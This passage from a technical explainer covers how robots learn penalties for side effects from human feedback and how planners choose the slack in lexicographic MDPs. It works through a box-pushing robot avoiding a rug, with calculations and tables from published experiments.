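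In the second step, Saisubramanian and colleagues generalize from the answers with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. The forest predicts the penalty from a few features of the state. In box-pushing these are whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, so a few rejected pushes on one patch of carpet affect the prediction for all carpet of that type. To tune the forest, they try random settings, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the remaining third until each third has been used for testing, and keep the settings with the smallest squared error. In the third step, the predictions become C₂, and the planner solves the augmented MDP.

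### What worked in the experiments

The tests covered box-pushing and a simulated car, both on 15-by-15 grids. The car crosses the grid to a goal, and each move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Each setting had five versions, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Query budgets went up to 7,000. A separate calculation set the slack just large enough to avoid all damage where that was possible.

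Corrections needed the fewest samples, since each one includes what the robot should do instead. Random queries and strict approval also reduced the damage substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because the robot never learned about mild damage. Exploration produced a usable penalty after a reasonable number of runs at all three rates. A planner that used a weighted sum of the task cost and the penalty did poorly with the same learned penalties.

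Demonstrations lagged, and a larger budget did not always help, though they still beat no feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons. A demonstration contains few examples of bad behaviour and no information about states the person never visits. It also doesn't show the robot which damage is mild and which is severe. The robot can't follow a demonstrated route that exceeds the slack, as may happen when the person doesn't keep within it (see the corrections row of the table).

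In the driving problem, methods based on random sampling gathered data across more of the state space than the others, which helped them. Exploration covered the least, mainly the area around the fastest policy, yet it worked well enough. The slack keeps the robot fairly close to its fastest route, so it may rarely need data about a rug at the far end of the house.

Strict approval performed worse when damage was unavoidable. If the whole floor is carpet, a strict judge rejects every push, so the robot cannot tell the delicate carpet from the doormat. Corrections still worked, because the person names the least harmful action. Demonstrations caught up with the other methods. These tests used only box-pushing, because the car can always avoid splashing by slowing down. The slack was 15% of the task cost.

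*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, combines the methods. It again found that corrections needed the least feedback and that demonstrations prevented less damage. Combining formats generally helped, but the best order depended on the task: demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot had to push a box past hazards, and after them when it had to avoid vases. The robot therefore chooses the format as it goes, weighing the chance that the person will answer against the effort the answer takes. It asks more questions in groups of states where earlier answers contradicted its predictions.

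Their planner adds the learned penalty to the task reward, with both weights set to 1, so no slack limits the loss on the task. In a simulated city with unavoidable damage, the average cost of reaching the goal rose 36%, from 36.1 to 49.2.

In all these simulations, a program supplied the feedback. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) tried the adaptive method with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to move a block to a bin without hitting a cardboard box or a glass bowl. They reported that the method sped up learning, but they still assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. Real answers are less reliable. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the options put to people can strongly affect the preferences they report. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward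 Learning from Human Feedback*, show that feedback can also reflect false beliefs about how the environment works. Someone who wrongly thinks the box scratches tiles will reject route C, and the robot will treat the rejection as a preference.

### When the state leaves out the rug

All of these methods depend on the robot's state including relevant features, such as where the rug is. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing features from the state. The box-pushing robot's state no longer included the surface type, only whether the robot was pushing. The car's state no longer included puddles and pedestrians, only its speed. Both became worse at avoiding damage, whether they learned from human feedback or exploration.

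The robot now gets different scores for pushes that look the same to it. Suppose 30% of the pushes in its data were on carpet and scored 10, and the rest scored 0. The forest's best prediction is then 3 for every push. If each minute on a route is one push, the predicted damage is 30 for route A, 36 for B and 45 for C. The robot picks A, which goes straight across the rug, because it has the lowest predicted damage, and a larger slack doesn't change that choice. Similarly, the car learns only that speed is bad on average, so it is as likely to slow down on a dry road as at a puddle.

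This is a serious weakness, because a designer who forgot to give the rug a cost may well have left it out of the state for the same reason. Adding the surface type afterwards means changing the states and transitions, but part of the method's appeal was that it left the task model unchanged.

For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose having a person change the room. They tested this with zero slack on a robot whose state did not include the surface type, using a list of 24 possible changes, such as moving a vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet. Learning from feedback failed, partly because the safer routes exceeded the slack. After watching at most five of the robot's runs, a simulated user could pick a change that prevented all the damage. The protective sheet would also work on a wall-to-wall carpet, but somebody would have to lay it in every room where the robot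 works.

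## Choosing the slack

Once the robot has a penalty for dirtying the rug, someone has to set the slack, which is the number of minutes it may spend keeping the rug clean. Saisubramanian and colleagues normally let the user choose it. A small slack leaves the robot little room to reduce damage, while a very large one could let it neglect the delivery. Most users won't know how many minutes it takes to keep the rug clean, so the 2022 article also gives an algorithm that computes the smallest slack that lets the robot do the job without causing any side effects.

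### Computing the slack that avoids all damage

The algorithm needs the task model and a record of which actions cause side effects in which states. Written in terms of costs, it runs as follows.

1. Set δ to infinity, in case no better answer turns up.
2. Solve the task alone and record the best task value from the starting state, $V_1^*$.
3. Disable every action that causes a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
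4. Check whether the robot can still complete the task. If it can't, return infinity.
5. Otherwise, solve the task again with the remaining actions, record the best value $\hat V_1$, and return

$$\delta = |\hat V_1 - V_1^*|$$

For the box, step 2 finds route A, which takes 10 minutes. Step 3 disables A and B because both do some damage, leaving only C. Step 5 finds that C takes 15 minutes and returns 15 − 10 = 5. The result is in minutes, the unit of the task, so nobody has to convert damage into time. The absolute value is needed for models that use rewards, where the two values would be −15 and −10.

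The proof that 5 is the minimum works by contradiction. If the robot needed more than 5 extra minutes to stay off the rug, step 5 could not have produced a clean route that takes exactly 5 more. If it needed only 4, some clean policy would take at most 14 minutes on average. But a clean policy can use only the actions that survived step 3, and the fastest policy using those actions takes 15 minutes. Randomizing doesn't help, because a policy that takes route A even occasionally isn't clean.

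### Where the estimate fails

If the carpet runs from wall to wall, step 3 removes every push and the algorithm returns infinity, which means that no amount of time will keep the carpet clean. The planner shouldn't use infinity as the slack, because that would put no limit on the robot's time, so the user has to pick a finite slack.

The algorithm can also return infinity in a room with plenty of bare floor if actions are uncertain. In one version of box-pushing that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested, a push slides to the right with probability 0.1. If the robot pushes the box along the left edge of a rug, the box will sometimes end up on the rug. Every push from there does damage, so step 3 has disabled them all and the robot can't finish. A clean policy has to keep the box further from the rug. If the room is too narrow for that, the algorithm returns infinity, even though the robot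 would have dirtied the rug on only some of its runs.

Mistakes in the learned penalty cause mistakes in the slack, because the proof assumes a correct record of which actions cause side effects. If the robot learned from a lenient judge who accepts route B, the algorithm disables only route A and returns a slack of 12 − 10 = 2 minutes. The robot then takes B and soils the rug. A false report that route C scratches the tiles would disable all three routes and make the slack infinite.

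The proof also assumes exact solutions. Suppose a fast approximate solver returns route B in step 2, at 12 minutes. The algorithm then returns a slack of 3, and a planner that adds 3 to the true optimum of 10 can't use route C. An error in step 5 instead gives the robot more time than it needs. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that in either case the planner still reduces damage as far as the resulting slack allows. Miura and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in their own planner. Its solver stops once it is within a small tolerance of the optimum, so the final policy may leave that much slack unused. With a tolerance of 0.01, they got the same values as from a full linear program.

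The estimate can also be correct but larger than the user will accept. Suppose route C brushes the fringe of the rug, with a damage score of 0.5, and the only clean route is the 40-minute one through the garden. The algorithm doesn't consider how much damage an action does, so it disables C along with A and B and returns a slack of 30 minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user override the value in such cases. In practice, the slack should be the smaller of the estimate and the most time the user is willing to lose, because slack above the estimate has no further benefit.

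### Slack sizes in published experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their estimates by giving the planner between 40% and 100% of the computed slack, in box-pushing and driving problems where the agent could avoid all damage. The penalties came from 7,000 queries to a simulated person or from 100 exploration runs. As the slack rose, average damage tended to fall and average task cost barely changed. They conclude that the estimates are reasonable and affect the task only slightly.

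The effect on the task is small partly because the estimates in the test problems were typically no more than 15% of the task cost, so even the full slack could add only about 15%. In the box example, the full slack adds 50%. The robot takes B when the slack is 40% of the estimate, or 2 minutes, and still takes B at 99%. It can use C only above 99%.

When damage was unavoidable and the algorithm returned no finite value, they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the estimates for avoidable damage were typically no higher. This justification is weak because those estimates measure how long it takes to get round a rug on certain grids, not how much time a user would give up for a slightly less dirty carpet when there is no way round. The figure also depends on the layout. For the box, 15% is a minute and a half, so the robot would go straight across the rug. It was also too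 little for Srivastava and colleagues' planner.

Another set of experiments used a car on a road with potholes. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride, and driving fast through a deep one may damage the car. Driving slowly takes longer, as in the puddle tests, so the car needs slack to slow down. A simulated person could also fill potholes or lower the speed limit if the damage exceeded their tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues varied both this tolerance and the slack, which ranged from 0 to 25% of the lowest possible cost of the original task. Raising the slack reduced damage more effectively than lowering the tolerance. With 25% slack, the car avoided all damage, whatever the tolerance.

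In their driving study, Wray and colleagues chose the 10-second slack for attentive drivers without calculating it from the map. They counted the time for each stretch of road as the driving time plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turns and other delays, so two extra stretches would use up the slack even if they had no length. A driver can agree to lose 10 seconds without seeing a map, which is an advantage over a calculated figure. But the slack may have no effect. If the nearest road where the car can drive itself is a 30-second detour, the route stays the same. Their algorithm also turns the overall slack into a much smaller allowance for each choice of road, which reduces the effect further.

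Some planners use slack only to treat near-ties as ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes an algorithm that takes the objectives in order and, for each one, keeps the actions whose value is the best or very close to it. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) ranks clearance from obstacles first and path length second for robots with physical limits on their motion. Given 10 seconds to plan, a planner with a user-set tolerance on clearance stayed within that tolerance and steadily shortened the path. An ordinary planner approached the best clearance about as quickly, but its path lengths varied widely.

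A slack of this size is a sensible minimum for the box too. If the robot's time estimates are accurate only to within half a minute, a 20-second advantage for the route across the rug may not be real, so the robot shouldn't dirty the rug for it.

### What a minute of slack buys

A slack set as a fixed percentage or number of seconds doesn't account for how much damage it prevents. For the box, a table of the least damage possible at each slack shows this.

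| Slack (minutes) | Damage with one fixed route | Average damage with a randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (A) | 10 |
| 1 | 10 (A) | 8 |
| 2 | 7 (B) | 6 |
| 3 | 7 (B) | 4 |
| 4 | 7 (B) | 2 |
| 5 | 0 (C) | 0 |
| 6 | 0 (C) | 0 |

On a graph with slack along the bottom, the deterministic results form a staircase, with drops at 2 and 5 minutes. The randomized results form a straight line from 10 down to 0. With a slack of δ minutes, the randomized policy takes C with probability δ/5 and A the rest of the time. Its average time is 10 + δ, which just meets the limit, and its average damage is

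$$10\left(1-\frac{\delta}{5}\right) = 10 - 2\delta \qquad (0 \le \delta \le 5)$$

It never uses route B, because mixing A and C to average 12 minutes does 6 points of damage, while B does 7.

Miura and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulated rescue, where a vehicle has to find a survivor quickly and, as a second objective, save fuel. As they varied the slack, the results of a deterministic planner jumped, while randomized policies balanced time and fuel more finely. Deterministic results don't always jump so sharply, at least for agents that learn by trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a learning agent's performance changed fairly gradually as its slack went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

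The slope of the line is the damage removed by each extra minute of slack, which is 2 units up to 5 minutes and zero after that. To decide whether a minute is worthwhile, the user needs some idea of how bad a unit of damage is compared with a minute of the robot's time. Suppose each unit takes someone 35 seconds to scrub out, and the household values a minute of the robot's time as much as a minute of scrubbing. A minute of slack then saves 70 seconds of scrubbing, so it is worthwhile. The break-even point is 30 seconds per unit. Below that, the robot should go straight across the rug. Above it, the robot should have the full 5 minutes, because each of those minutes removes the same amount of damage.

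With fixed routes, the number of units removed per extra minute varies from step to step. Going from A to B removes 3 units for 2 minutes, or 1.5 per minute. Going from B to C removes 7 units for 3 minutes, or about 2.3 per minute. The household that scrubs for 35 seconds per unit would lose time by allowing 2 minutes of slack, since B saves 105 seconds of scrubbing but takes the robot 120 seconds longer. If it raised the slack a little at a time and stopped at the first step that lost time, it would stay with route A. But C saves 350 seconds of scrubbing compared with A and takes 300 seconds longer, so the household would do better with C. Anyone using a deterministic planner needs to check the full range of slacks before choosing one.

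Randomized policies don't have this problem. If a later minute of slack reduced side effects more than an earlier one, the planner could mix the policies on either side to spread the reduction evenly, as it does here by mixing A and C. Each extra minute therefore reduces side effects by at most as much as the one before, so the user can stop raising the slack once another minute would reduce them too little to be worth it.

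The planner doesn't weigh the extra time it takes against the side effects it avoids. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that it will use all of its slack even if the improvement is minimal. Their example is an agent that avoids all damage with a slack of 50% of the optimal task value, but has an expected penalty of only 3 with a slack of 25%. On a 10-minute job, the larger slack would add two and a half minutes and remove 3 units, or 1.2 per minute, and the household above should refuse it. The dirty fringe is a far worse case. Taking the garden route instead of route C adds 25 minutes and removes half a unit, or one unit every 50 minutes. With the estimated slack of 30 minutes, the robot would take the garden route every time.

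### Getting the number from the user

Miura and colleagues point out that the method assumes that, for some problems, people find it easier to state an acceptable loss than a hard limit. This seems plausible for 10 seconds of driving but less so for a rug, since few people know how many minutes a cleaner rug is worth until they see the choices. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that picking the right slack can be difficult because it requires a deep understanding of the trade-offs. They suggest changing the algorithm to present solutions for a range of slack values so the user can compare them. For the box, the user would see three routes with their times and stains. The extra computing is modest, because the planner solves for the task alone once and then minimizes damage once for each slack value.

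It may also be possible to infer a slack from past choices. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, model decision-makers who rank several objectives and disregard small differences on each. Their examples are inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplants. In their model, the probability that someone considers option x significantly better than option y on objective i is

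$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)}}$$

Here r_i is the option's score on the objective, α_i measures how consistently the person chooses, and ε_i is the threshold at which a difference starts to matter. The probability passes one half exactly when the difference in scores exceeds ε_i. If neither option is significantly better, the choice depends on the next objective. The method fits the scores, the thresholds and the consistency to people's recorded preferences.

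For the box, the robot already knows the times, so it would mainly have to learn the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 minutes and α is 1 per minute. The model then gives an 18% chance that the householder considers A significantly faster than B, which takes 2 minutes longer, and an 82% chance that they consider it significantly faster than C, which takes 5 minutes longer.

A threshold of this kind can't replace the slack without some care, because it applies to pairs of options. A householder who consistently applies a threshold of 3.5 minutes prefers B to A, since B is cleaner and the extra 2 minutes don't matter. They prefer C to B for the same reason, as the difference is 3 minutes. But they prefer A to C, because 5 minutes do matter. These preferences form a cycle, so no route is best. The planner avoids the cycle by measuring every route against the fastest one. With a slack of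 3.5 minutes, the limit is 13.5 minutes and the robot takes B.

### Minutes or percentages

A slack can be an amount or a percentage. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. In the box example, 20% of the fastest time is 2 minutes, so the robot takes B. If the box starts further away, adding 20 minutes to every route, the fastest time is 30 minutes, 20% of it is 6 minutes, and the robot takes C. With a fixed slack of 2 minutes, it would still take B. The rug and the detour are the same in both cases, so a fixed number of minutes fits better here. A percentage makes more sense if longer jobs involve more rugs.

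Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives*, a manual page for the commercial solver that Miura and colleagues used for their linear programs, explains how absolute and relative tolerances work. If the lowest cost on the first objective is 100 and the user sets an absolute tolerance of 20, the solver optimizes the next objective among solutions that cost at most 120. If the user sets both tolerances, the looser one applies. Entering 2 minutes and 50% for the box therefore gives the robot 5 minutes of slack rather than 2.

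These rules apply only to models in which some variables must be whole numbers. If every variable is continuous, as in the linear program for the best randomized policy, the solver ignores the percentage and interprets the absolute tolerance differently. Gurobi suggests adding a dummy yes-or-no variable, which makes the rules apply again but makes the problem much slower to solve. It is simpler to solve for the fastest time first and then add the time limit to the model as an ordinary constraint.

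A percentage slack can also go wrong when the model uses rewards. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* defines a relative slack that accepts any action whose value is at least (1 − the percentage) times the best value. This works if the values are positive. If the box's times become negative rewards, the best value is −10, and a slack of 20% requires at least −8, which no route achieves. Gurobi instead sets the slack to the percentage times the absolute value of the optimum, which gives the intended limit of −12.

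Discounting distorts both kinds of slack. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the fastest path takes ten one-minute steps. A user who enters a slack of 5, intending to allow 5 extra minutes, allows paths of up to 20 steps instead of 15. A slack of 50% allows up to 17 steps, also instead of 15. The estimation algorithm avoids this problem because it subtracts one discounted value from another.

### Three or more objectives

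With two objectives, more slack on the task never makes the damage worse, but with three, more slack on the first objective can make the third worse. For example, suppose battery use is again the third cost, but the slack on damage is now 3 units. Route A uses 5% of the charge, B uses 4% and C uses 9%.

| Slack on time | Routes within the time limit | Least damage | Limit on damage | Route chosen | Battery used |
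|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 13 | A | 5% |
| 2 | A, B | 7 | 10 | B | 4% |
| 5 | A, B, C | 0 | 3 | C | 9% |

Raising the slack on time from 0 to 2 minutes slightly reduces battery use. Raising it from 2 to 5 more than doubles battery use, because a clean route becomes available and the limit on damage drops from 10 to 3. That rules out A and B, which use less battery.

Miura and colleagues explain that results fluctuate in their car-racing problem because more slack on time lets the car change its velocity less, which tightens the limit on velocity changes when the planner minimizes entries into unsafe locations. In their tests, the results fluctuated more with the deterministic planner than with the best randomized policies. They set the slack on time and the slack on velocity changes to the same number in each test, although the two objectives have different units. This keeps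 the graphs simple but doesn't show how to set the slacks for a real machine.

A designer with several objectives should therefore set the slacks in order of priority, starting with the highest, and recheck the lower ones after changing a higher one. Having more objectives also makes it harder to show the user a range of results. Three slack values for time and three for damage give nine plans to compare, and three for another objective would make 27.

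Percentage slacks also cause a problem for objectives below the first rank. If the robot has 5 minutes to spare, it can avoid all damage, so the least possible damage is 0, and a 30% slack on 0 is still 0. The robot then has to take a route that does no damage, even if one that barely touches the fringe would use half as much battery.

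## Computing a policy by limiting the loss of each action

Once the model has a time cost, a side-effect penalty and a slack, the planner has to find a policy, and there are far too many to compare one by one. A robot with four moves in each cell of a 15-by-15 grid has 4²²⁵ deterministic policies, a number with 136 digits. *Lexicographic value iteration* (LVI), which Wray and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead limits the time that each action can waste. In each state it discards the actions that exceed the limit, and then it finds the least damaging policy that uses only the rest. Rustagi and colleagues still used it in 2025 to compute the policy for each context.

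### The algorithm

LVI builds on *value iteration*, the standard method for an MDP with one objective. Value iteration starts by giving every state a rough value, say 0, and improves the values in repeated sweeps. In each sweep it works out, for every state s and action a, the cost of taking that action now and then continuing at the current values:

$$Q_1(s,a) = C_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_1(s')$$

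T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The smallest Q₁ in a state becomes that state's new value V₁(s). The sweeps continue until the values hardly change.

LVI then runs in three steps.

1. Run value iteration on the task cost alone, which gives V₁(s), the shortest expected time from every state.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose loss is within the per-action slack η:

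$$A_2(s) = \{a : Q_1(s,a) - V_1(s) \le \eta\}$$

3. Run value iteration again on the side-effect penalty, choosing only among the actions in A₂(s). The final policy takes the action with the least expected damage.

In the box example, step 1 gives a value of 10 minutes. Route A loses nothing, B loses 2 minutes and C loses 5. If η is 2, step 2 keeps A and B, and step 3 picks B. If η is 5, step 2 keeps all three routes and step 3 picks C. Adding a third objective, such as battery use, would require repeating steps 2 and 3 with a separate per-action slack on damage.

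The values settle because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.95 and a step never costs more than one minute, the starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most 20 minutes, and about 150 sweeps bring every value to within 0.01. Wray and colleagues stop when no value has changed by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ in a sweep, which ensures that the values are within ε of the true ones. The second run of value iteration, which computes the damage, settles for the same reason, since V₁ has stopped changing by then and the list of permitted actions stays fixed.

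That argument covers any problem with a single order of objectives. If the order differs between groups of states, Wray and colleagues have to assume that the group with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein use a single order and prove convergence without that assumption.

An action that loses exactly η can end up on either side of the limit, because the computed values are slightly off. For the box, a designer who wants to keep route C should set η a little above 5.

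### From a limit on each step to a limit on the whole job

Q₁ counts only the delay caused by the action itself, because it is calculated as if the robot will be as fast as possible afterwards. Any time the robot loses at the next step is counted only in the next state's Q₁. To find how much time the whole policy can lose, we have to add up the losses at each step.

Let π be the policy that LVI returns. The extra time it takes from state s, compared with the fastest policy, splits into the loss of its first action and the discounted extra time from wherever that action leads:

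$$V_1^{\pi}(s) - V_1(s) = \big[Q_1(s,\pi(s)) - V_1(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\big[V_1^{\pi}(s') - V_1(s')\big]$$

Step 2 ensures that the first bracket is at most η. The second bracket splits in the same way, into another loss of at most η and the extra time after that, and so on. Each later loss picks up one more factor of γ, so

$$V_1^{\pi}(s) - V_1(s) \;\le\; \eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

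To keep the whole policy within an overall slack δ, the designer therefore sets

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 5 minutes, η is 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds, per action. The bound holds from every state. If someone pushes the robot into a far corner of the room, the rest of its journey will take at most 5 discounted minutes longer than the fastest journey from there.

Wray and colleagues describe this as a worst-case guarantee. The policy uses up the full 5 minutes only if it loses the full 15 seconds at every step and never stops. They add that the designer can relax the bound in practice, but do not explain how.

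### The robot still crosses the rug

In the box example, the user allows a loss of 5 minutes, which is exactly enough for route C. LVI converts this to a per-action slack of 0.25. Route B loses 2 minutes and route C loses 5, so step 2 discards both, and the robot pushes the box across the rug without using any of the allowed 5 minutes.

The rule is this strict because it reserves part of the slack for losses that never happen. Since 1/(1 − γ) is 20, the rule in effect divides the slack among 20 choices, but this job has only one. The user would have to set a slack of 40 minutes to let the robot use route B and 100 minutes to let it use route C, although the job lasts only 10 minutes. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the rule even stricter. At 0.99, the robot can use route C only if the slack is at least 500 minutes.

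The designer could skip the formula and set η to 5. That works for one room, but it guarantees only that the robot will lose no more than 100 minutes. Suppose the robot has to push the box through four such rooms in a row, each with its own rug and the same three routes. The loss in the second room is multiplied by 0.95, in the third by 0.90 and in the fourth by 0.86.

| Per-action slack η | Route in every room | Discounted minutes lost | Discounted damage | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
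|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A | 0 | 37.1 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 7.4 | 26.0 | 40 |
| 5 | C | 18.5 | 0 | 100 |

If a user allows 5 extra minutes, the obvious plan is to go around one rug and straight over the other three. LVI can't produce this plan with a single η, because the rooms are identical and it makes the same choice in each. Its plan either crosses all four rugs and uses none of the extra time, or goes around all four and takes more than 5 extra minutes.

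Splitting a route into small steps doesn't help much. Suppose the robot moves one cell a minute in four directions on an open 15-by-15 grid, the size Saisubramanian and colleagues used. A step away from the goal takes a minute, and undoing it takes another. For a robot n moves from the goal, the loss from that step is γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ discounted minutes. At ten moves, the loss is 1.17 minutes, well over the limit of 0.25. It drops below 0.25 only at 41 moves or more, but no cell on the grid is more than 28 moves from the goal. So with a slack of 5 minutes, the robot can avoid a rug only by taking another path that is just as short, which it could do without any slack.

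Miura and colleagues write that LVI can't guarantee the best policy because the rule discards too many actions. They cite a result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that LVI's policies can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. The box shows why, since LVI with a slack of 5 minutes sends the robot across the rug however high the damage score of route A.

### Loosening the rule safely

If the designer knows how many choices in a job can lose time, they can divide the slack among only those choices. The box job has one such choice, so η can be 5 in the starting state and the loss still can't exceed 5 minutes. In the four rooms, the losses add up to at most η(1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86), or 3.71η, so η can be 1.35, more than five times what the standard formula allows. The robot still takes route A in every room, since even route B loses 2 minutes.

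The designer can also try several values of η, compute the task value of each resulting policy, and keep the least damaging policy whose loss from the start is within δ. Evaluating a fixed policy takes little computation compared with planning. For the single room, this gives route C, which takes 15 minutes, the limit. The designer should try the whole range of values and not stop at the first one that fails, because a larger η can lead to a smaller loss. For example, a larger η may allow one clean detour that adds 5 minutes, where a smaller η allowed only a series of 2-minute delays that add up to more.

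Skipping this check is risky because a loose η may let the robot do nothing. Suppose the robot can also wait for a minute before choosing a route. Route A stays available, so waiting has a Q₁ of 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, a loss of only half a minute. With η at 5, LVI permits waiting, and waiting does no damage. If route C is closed, the least damaging policy is to keep waiting and never deliver the box. Its task value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 minutes, a loss of 10 minutes, which is well within the guaranteed limit of 100.

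The trap remains even when route C is open. Waiting and C both cause zero damage, so if the programmer breaks ties in favour of the lower Q₁, the agent will choose waiting, at 10.5, over C, at 15, in every minute of the day. Computing the value of the whole policy exposes the mistake, because that value is 20 minutes and the limit is 15. The strict setting of 0.25 prevents the mistake, because waiting loses more than that.

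### Which slack does the side-effects planner use?

The work on side effects uses two different slacks. The estimation algorithm of Saisubramanian and colleagues returns an overall slack, measured at the starting state, but their article's explanation of lexicographic MDPs gives the per-action rule, with η = (1 − γ)δ.

The algorithm's estimate doesn't fit the printed rule. For the box, the estimate is 5 minutes. The rule turns this into an η of 0.25, which excludes the route that the algorithm measured. In the four rooms, the estimate is 18.5, which gives an η of 0.93, and the robot dirties all four rugs.

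Saisubramanian and colleagues don't say how their own planner applies the slack. In the article, they write that they solved the problem with "a lexicographic variant of LAO*", but they don't describe the variant. LAO* is a search algorithm that saves work by examining only the states the robot might reach under the best plan found so far. In their shorter 2020 paper, they write only that the agent solves the model optimally with the given δ, and they name no solver.

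The driving results suggest that the planner didn't follow the printed rule. A fast move costs 1 and a slow one costs 2, so slowing down at a puddle loses exactly 1 at that step. With γ at 0.95, a route of fast moves has a task value of at most 20. The estimated slacks were typically no more than 15% of the task cost, or 3 at most. The printed rule would turn a slack of 3 into 0.15 per action, so the car could never slow down for a puddle and could avoid splashing people only by taking an equally fast road without puddles. Yet the planner cut the damage a good deal. The test roads may have offered plenty of equally fast alternatives, but it seems more likely that the solver treated δ as a limit on the whole journey, or used it directly as the limit on each action.

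Anyone rebuilding the method has to settle this themselves, and if they use LVI, they need to estimate η. One possible estimate is the largest loss of any single action along the clean policy from the last step of the slack algorithm, which is 5 minutes for both the box and the four rooms. The designer then has to check the value of the resulting policy, because a limit of 5 minutes per action gives little indication of the total loss.

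### Running times

LVI's main attraction is that it takes little more computation than ordinary value iteration. Wray and colleagues timed it on the driving problem with attentive and tired drivers, using road maps of parts of ten US cities. They compared it with value iteration on a single weighted sum of the two costs, and also ran LVI on a graphics processor. The table gives the times in seconds for six of the cities.

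| City | States | Weighted sum | LVI | LVI on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

With two objectives, LVI runs value iteration twice, so it should take about twice as long as a single run. In seven of the ten cities it took between two and a little over four times as long. In the three slowest cities, San Francisco, Boston and New York, it added only 8 to 12% to the running time. The number of states does not reliably predict the running time. LVI solved Los Angeles 17 times faster than San Francisco, although Los Angeles has more states.

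Graphics processors suit the method because each state's update depends only on the values from the previous sweep, so the processor can update many states at once. Wray and colleagues copy the model to the graphics processor before the first sweep and copy the policy back after the last one, which avoids slow transfers in between. The graphics processor cut the running time for the New York map from four and a half hours to under nine minutes, but it was slightly slower for Chicago, the smallest map.

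These times are for 2015 hardware, and a current machine would be much faster. But LVI still has to update every state in the model, including those for rooms the robot will never enter. Running LVI repeatedly, as Rustagi and colleagues do for their contexts and conflict repairs, multiplies the computation.

### When the robot is unsure of the state

LVI assumes that the robot always knows its state. Wray and Zilberstein dropped that assumption for the driving problem. Their car can't directly observe whether the driver is tired, so it relies on a sensor, such as an eye tracker, that is right 75% of the time.

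The planner therefore works with a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose the belief gives a 20% chance that the driver is tired. An attentive driver has a 10% chance of becoming tired between one junction and the next, so the probability that the driver is tired rises to 28% by the next junction. If the sensor then reports a tired driver, it rises to 54%. A policy specifies an action for each belief instead of each state. On a map of part of Boston, the computed policy differed between a 20% and an 80% chance that the driver was tired.

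The per-action rule and its proof also extend to beliefs. For each belief, the planner keeps the actions whose expected loss is at most η and chooses among them by the second objective. As before, setting η to (1 − γ)δ keeps the total loss within δ. Wray and Zilberstein argue that slack matters even more here, because two actions will almost never tie exactly at a given belief.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so exact planning is very expensive. Their faster version updates the values at a finite set of stored beliefs and uses the results for the beliefs in between. This introduces an error, and they shrink the per-action slack to make up for it:

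$$\eta = \max\left\{0,\;\; (1-\gamma)\,\delta - \frac{C_{max}-C_{min}}{1-\gamma}\,d\right\}$$

C_max and C_min are the largest and smallest costs of a step. d is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest stored one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. As the stored beliefs fill the space, d falls to zero and the formula becomes the original one.

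The correction can reduce the slack to zero. If γ is 0.95, δ is 5 and step costs differ by at most 1, the formula gives 0.25 − 20d, which is positive only if d is below 0.0125. Even if the car is sure of everything except whether the driver is tired, reaching that d takes more than 80 stored beliefs for each position on the map. Wray and Zilberstein stored about five for each combination of position and driving mode in their experiments. With five beliefs, d is at least 0.2, and the formula leaves no slack unless δ is above 80. A designer using this version will have to relax the bound and then check the policy by simulation.

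The method runs quickly on a graphics processor. Planning 500 steps ahead took 351 seconds for a New York map with 1,064 states and about 40 minutes for a Boston map with 2,228. Wray and Zilberstein estimate that the graphics processor was 195 to 585 times faster than an ordinary processor, after adjusting for the ordinary processor planning only 10 steps ahead. They acknowledge that the two programs stored their data differently, so part of the speedup may come from the programming rather than the hardware.

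### Costs set by the worst moment

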